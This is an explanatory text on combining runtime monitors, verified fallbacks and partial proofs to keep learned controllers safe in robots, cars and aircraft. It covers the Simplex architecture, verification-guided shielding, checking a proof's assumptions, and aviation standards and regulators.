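A thousand robots with the same barrier have the same faults. Suppose a software update introduces a fault that endangers 1% of missions, and every robot starts a mission straight after the update. About 10 robots would be in danger before anyone could react. If only 10 robots received the update at first, the expected number in danger would be 0.1, and an alarm on one of them could stop the update from reaching the other 990.

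Average catch rates can be misleading. A monitor that catches 80% of dangerous missions may catch four kinds of fault every time and a fifth kind never. If the whole fleet has the fifth kind, every dangerous mission will end unsafely. The fallback may also fail when many machines need it at once, such as when 500 drones have to divert to the same spare landing pad.

The risk of a fault in a barrier shared across a fleet is a strong reason to keep working on a proof, which would rule out the fault on every machine before deployment. But if the model used in the proof is faulty, the proof is wrong for the whole fleet, and it is more useful to release the update in stages with a monitor.

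Given these answers, a monitor is usually the better choice for the warehouse robot, because stopping is safe and quick and disrupts little work. For the satellite, it is better to use both methods. A monitor can cover the approach while the engineer spends the remaining proof effort on the last few metres, where backing away is hardest.

For the aircraft, a monitor alone is hard to justify if the only fallback is a risky landing. The engineer should continue with the proof or choose a simpler controller that is easier to verify. Although an aircraft cannot stop in flight, Auto GCAS works because its fallback is a short, familiar manoeuvre, after which the pilot regains control.

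### The Simplex architecture

The usual way to combine an unproved controller with a trusted fallback is the *Simplex architecture*, a name Nagarajan and colleagues trace to 1998 work by Seto and others. A capable but unproved controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified fallback when necessary. Most of the proof effort then goes into the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

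Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm that makes this decision at every step:

1. Calculate the state that the machine would reach next with the unproved controller's input.
2. Check whether the fallback is safe from that state, using a region worked out in advance.
3. If it is, allow the input. Otherwise, use the fallback's input.

With brakes that give 5 m/s², the car can stop safely if its distance from the wall is at least v²/10, or 40 metres at 20 m/s. Suppose it is travelling at that speed 43 metres from the wall, the policy's command is to coast, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. Coasting until the next check would bring the car to 41 metres, so the monitor allows it. Coasting for another 0.1 seconds would bring it to 39 metres, which is too close to stop, so the fallback brakes immediately and the car stops one metre from the wall.

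This guarantee does not depend on the learned barrier, so the car would still stop in time even if the barrier were wrong at every state. Once an engineer has verified a fallback in this way, a proof about the learned barrier adds little to safety, though it can still help the machine avoid sudden interventions.

For a complicated machine, the safe region may be too hard to calculate in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the next state and check that it avoids every obstacle and ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. This is usually feasible in real time, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulation is more sensitive to sensor noise and model errors.

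In this version, even the fallback can be an unproved neural network that proposes a new escape path at each step. If the latest proposal fails the check, the machine follows the last path that passed. The proof depends on the check and the machine's ability to follow the path.

The designer must also decide when the unproved controller may take over again. If it regains control as soon as the machine returns to the safe region, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out the brakes and alarms passengers. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to reset them.

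### Monitoring only the unproved regions

A partial proof can reduce the amount of monitoring. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a *shield*, which checks each action of a learned policy and replaces it if it is unsafe. They switched the shield on only where they had not proved the policy safe. The method has five steps:

1. Split the space of possible inputs into regions, and use random samples to find those that appear safe.
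2. Try to prove the policy safe in each of these regions with an exact verifier, and move any region with a counterexample to the unsafe list.
3. Merge neighbouring unsafe regions, because a long list takes time to search. One of their test problems produced about 60,000.
4. Describe the merged regions with a short logical formula.
5. While the machine runs, activate the shield only when the current input lies in one of them.

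Merging may include some safe regions, which makes the shield run more often than necessary but does not weaken the guarantee.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on two navigation problems, with five policies for each. In the second problem, a robot navigates without a map. Overhead here means computing time relative to running the policy alone.

| Problem | Overhead, shield always on | Share of time shield was on with partial proof | Overhead with partial proof |
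|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, movement in a plane | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.3% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

On Particle World, the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. On Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact verifier to save time, so those results have only a statistical guarantee from the samples. They also left step 4 out of the timing tests because checking the formula was slightly slower than searching the list.

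The five Particle World policies had no collisions in 100 random trials without the shield, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. These policies therefore could not be fully proven safe, but a partial proof was still useful.

An engineer with a learned barrier can use the same idea, with the verifier's undecided regions in place of the unsafe ones, but a proof that the rate condition holds in some region is weaker than Corsi and colleagues' proof that the policy's action was safe, because the machine can move from that region into one where the condition fails.

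For example, a monitor for the car's faulty barrier that ran only where the rate condition fails would raise its alarm too late for the car to stop from 20 m/s. The monitored region would have to extend to 42 metres from the wall to cover the stopping distance and the 2 metres the car travels between checks.

### Checking the assumptions of a finished proof

A monitor remains useful after a successful proof because it can check whether the proof still applies. Suppose an engineer has proved the barrier d − v²/9 for a car whose brakes give at least 4.5 m/s². If a brake test measures only 4 m/s², the proof no longer covers this car, even if it is parked and in no danger. Rather than make an emergency stop, the car can switch to the more cautious barrier d − v²/8, which is valid for the weaker brakes, or stay parked until someone repairs them.

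Each assumption needs its own check. For the vancomycin controller, doctors could compare blood tests with the model's predicted concentrations, and suspend automatic dosing if the patient clears the drug too slowly. For a robot, the software can check that the controller responds on time, the load is within its limit and the sensor readings are plausible. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate why the last check matters. If an F-16's navigation system fails, Auto GCAS must not roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

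Some assumptions are hard to observe in normal operation. A car that brakes gently all day gives little information about its maximum braking, so the engineer has to schedule a test.

### Can a monitor replace a proof?

Cao and colleagues propose monitoring and intervention instead of complete verification, because some learned systems are too complicated to verify and retraining on counterexamples does not guarantee that the new barrier is valid everywhere. Results from Corsi and colleagues support this to some extent. They verified hundreds of trained policies and found that none was safe for every input, so an engineer who insisted on a full proof could not have deployed any of them.

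Engineers can also improve the learned controller in a Simplex system without repeating the verification, because the proof does not depend on that controller.

Others regard monitoring as an addition to verification. Henzinger and colleagues call their monitor an alternative to offline verification in their paper's summary, but describe the two as complementary in the discussion. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say a monitor should increase confidence in a controller that already deserves some. In the example of 10,000 missions, a poor controller that would cause 1,000 accidents would still cause 240 with the same monitor.

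Hobbs and colleagues also advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller would do the job, or where engineers can verify the main controller completely. A monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and new opportunities for hackers.

Supporters of monitoring can argue that a good Simplex system does not depend on the quality of the learned controller, provided the fallback is safe from every state in which it may have to take over. Engineers then have to prove that the fallback is safe from those states and show that the monitor switches in time. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and the fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If a failure of the learned controller could destroy the aircraft, both have to meet the strictest requirements.

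A monitor can replace a proof of the learned barrier if the engineer can prove that the monitor and the fallback are safe. This is often much easier, because a fallback such as braking to a halt is simpler than driving through a crowded warehouse. A monitor that only collects statistical evidence doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't guarantee what fraction of violations it will catch. An engineer can rely on such a monitor alone only where an occasional accident is acceptable.

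### What the standards and regulators say

The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, which ASTM lists as active, applies mainly to uncrewed aircraft and allows runtime assurance instead of or alongside traditional design assurance. The learned controller does not need the usual evidence of safety, but the monitor, the switch and the fallback must have it.

The standard distinguishes requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". The designer must:

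- develop the monitor, switch and fallback to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires
- determine the coverage and operate the system only within it
- quantify the effect of all delays
- detect and handle failures of the monitor, switch and fallback

The designer should also specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and keep false alarms within it, since ASTM sets no general figure. ASTM recommends against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. If the aircraft leaves its predefined limits, the whole runtime-assurance system has failed, even if the alarm was correct.

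European rules for machine learning in aviation are less settled. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

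In a paper for an International Civil Aviation Organization meeting, EASA describes AI assurance as including verification, robustness testing and performance monitoring. All of this evidence applies to a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. This is consistent with using monitoring and verification together, although the paper does not rank them.

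The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were also drafting guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning. As of August 2025, they aimed to publish the guidelines in June 2026.

### How to word the safety claim

A safety claim should state what the evidence covers and which assumptions it needs. For the examples in this section, suitable claims would be:

- *Complete proof:* If the brakes give at least 4.5 m/s², the sensors are exact and the controller responds without delay, a car that starts with d ≥ v²/9 and always satisfies the rate condition never hits the wall.
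- *Simplex:* If the brakes give at least 5 m/s², the sensors are exact and every check and brake command takes effect on time, a car that starts with room to stop never hits the wall, whatever the learned policy does.
- *Partial proof with a shield:* The policy's actions are safe throughout the listed regions. Everywhere else, the shield checks each action and replaces it if necessary, assuming that the model of the robot and its surroundings is correct.
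- *Statistical monitor:* If the barrier is valid, the probability of an alarm is at most 5% per run. In tests with six deliberate faults, stopping at the alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19 out of 180.

The 5% limits false alarms, not missed faults, so the last claim should not say that the monitor is 95% reliable. The claim should also name the settings used. Cao and colleagues' robot test used an impatient threshold with a false-alarm bound of about 27%, so an engineer who quotes its results has to quote that bound too.

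For a proof, the engineer should keep the exact versions of the barrier and the policy, the model with all its limits, the verifier's settings and a map of the proved regions. For a monitor, the log should include the measured states, the inputs, the value of B, the computing time of each check, and every alarm and the fallback's response to it. Cao and colleagues save whole runs for retraining and change the barrier only between runs, because a change during a run would invalidate their false-alarm guarantee.

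Needless stops are hard to count from such a log because it doesn't show what would have happened without the fallback. To find out, the engineer can replay the run in a simulator from the moment of the alarm, with the fallback disabled. The engineer can also run the monitor for a trial period without letting it trigger the fallback, while a person supervises the machine, and record what happens after each alarm.

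Some events should always lead to a new verification:

- a change to the barrier, or to a policy that the proof covers
- a new payload, sensor, brake system or operating area outside the proved limits
- a measurement that contradicts an assumption
- a failure of the fallback
- an accident without an alarm

Replacing the learned policy in a Simplex system does not invalidate the proof of the fallback. ASTM's 2021 edition allows such upgrades after certification and is meant to keep changes to the approval small. But the engineer should remeasure the false-alarm rate, since a more aggressive policy may trigger the fallback much more often.

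A confirmed violation in a proved region is particularly serious because the underlying error may affect every other proved region. If the proof is correct, the condition cannot fail there in the modelled machine, so the model, the sensors or the software must differ from what the engineer assumed. The engineer should suspend the claim for all proved regions until the cause is clear.
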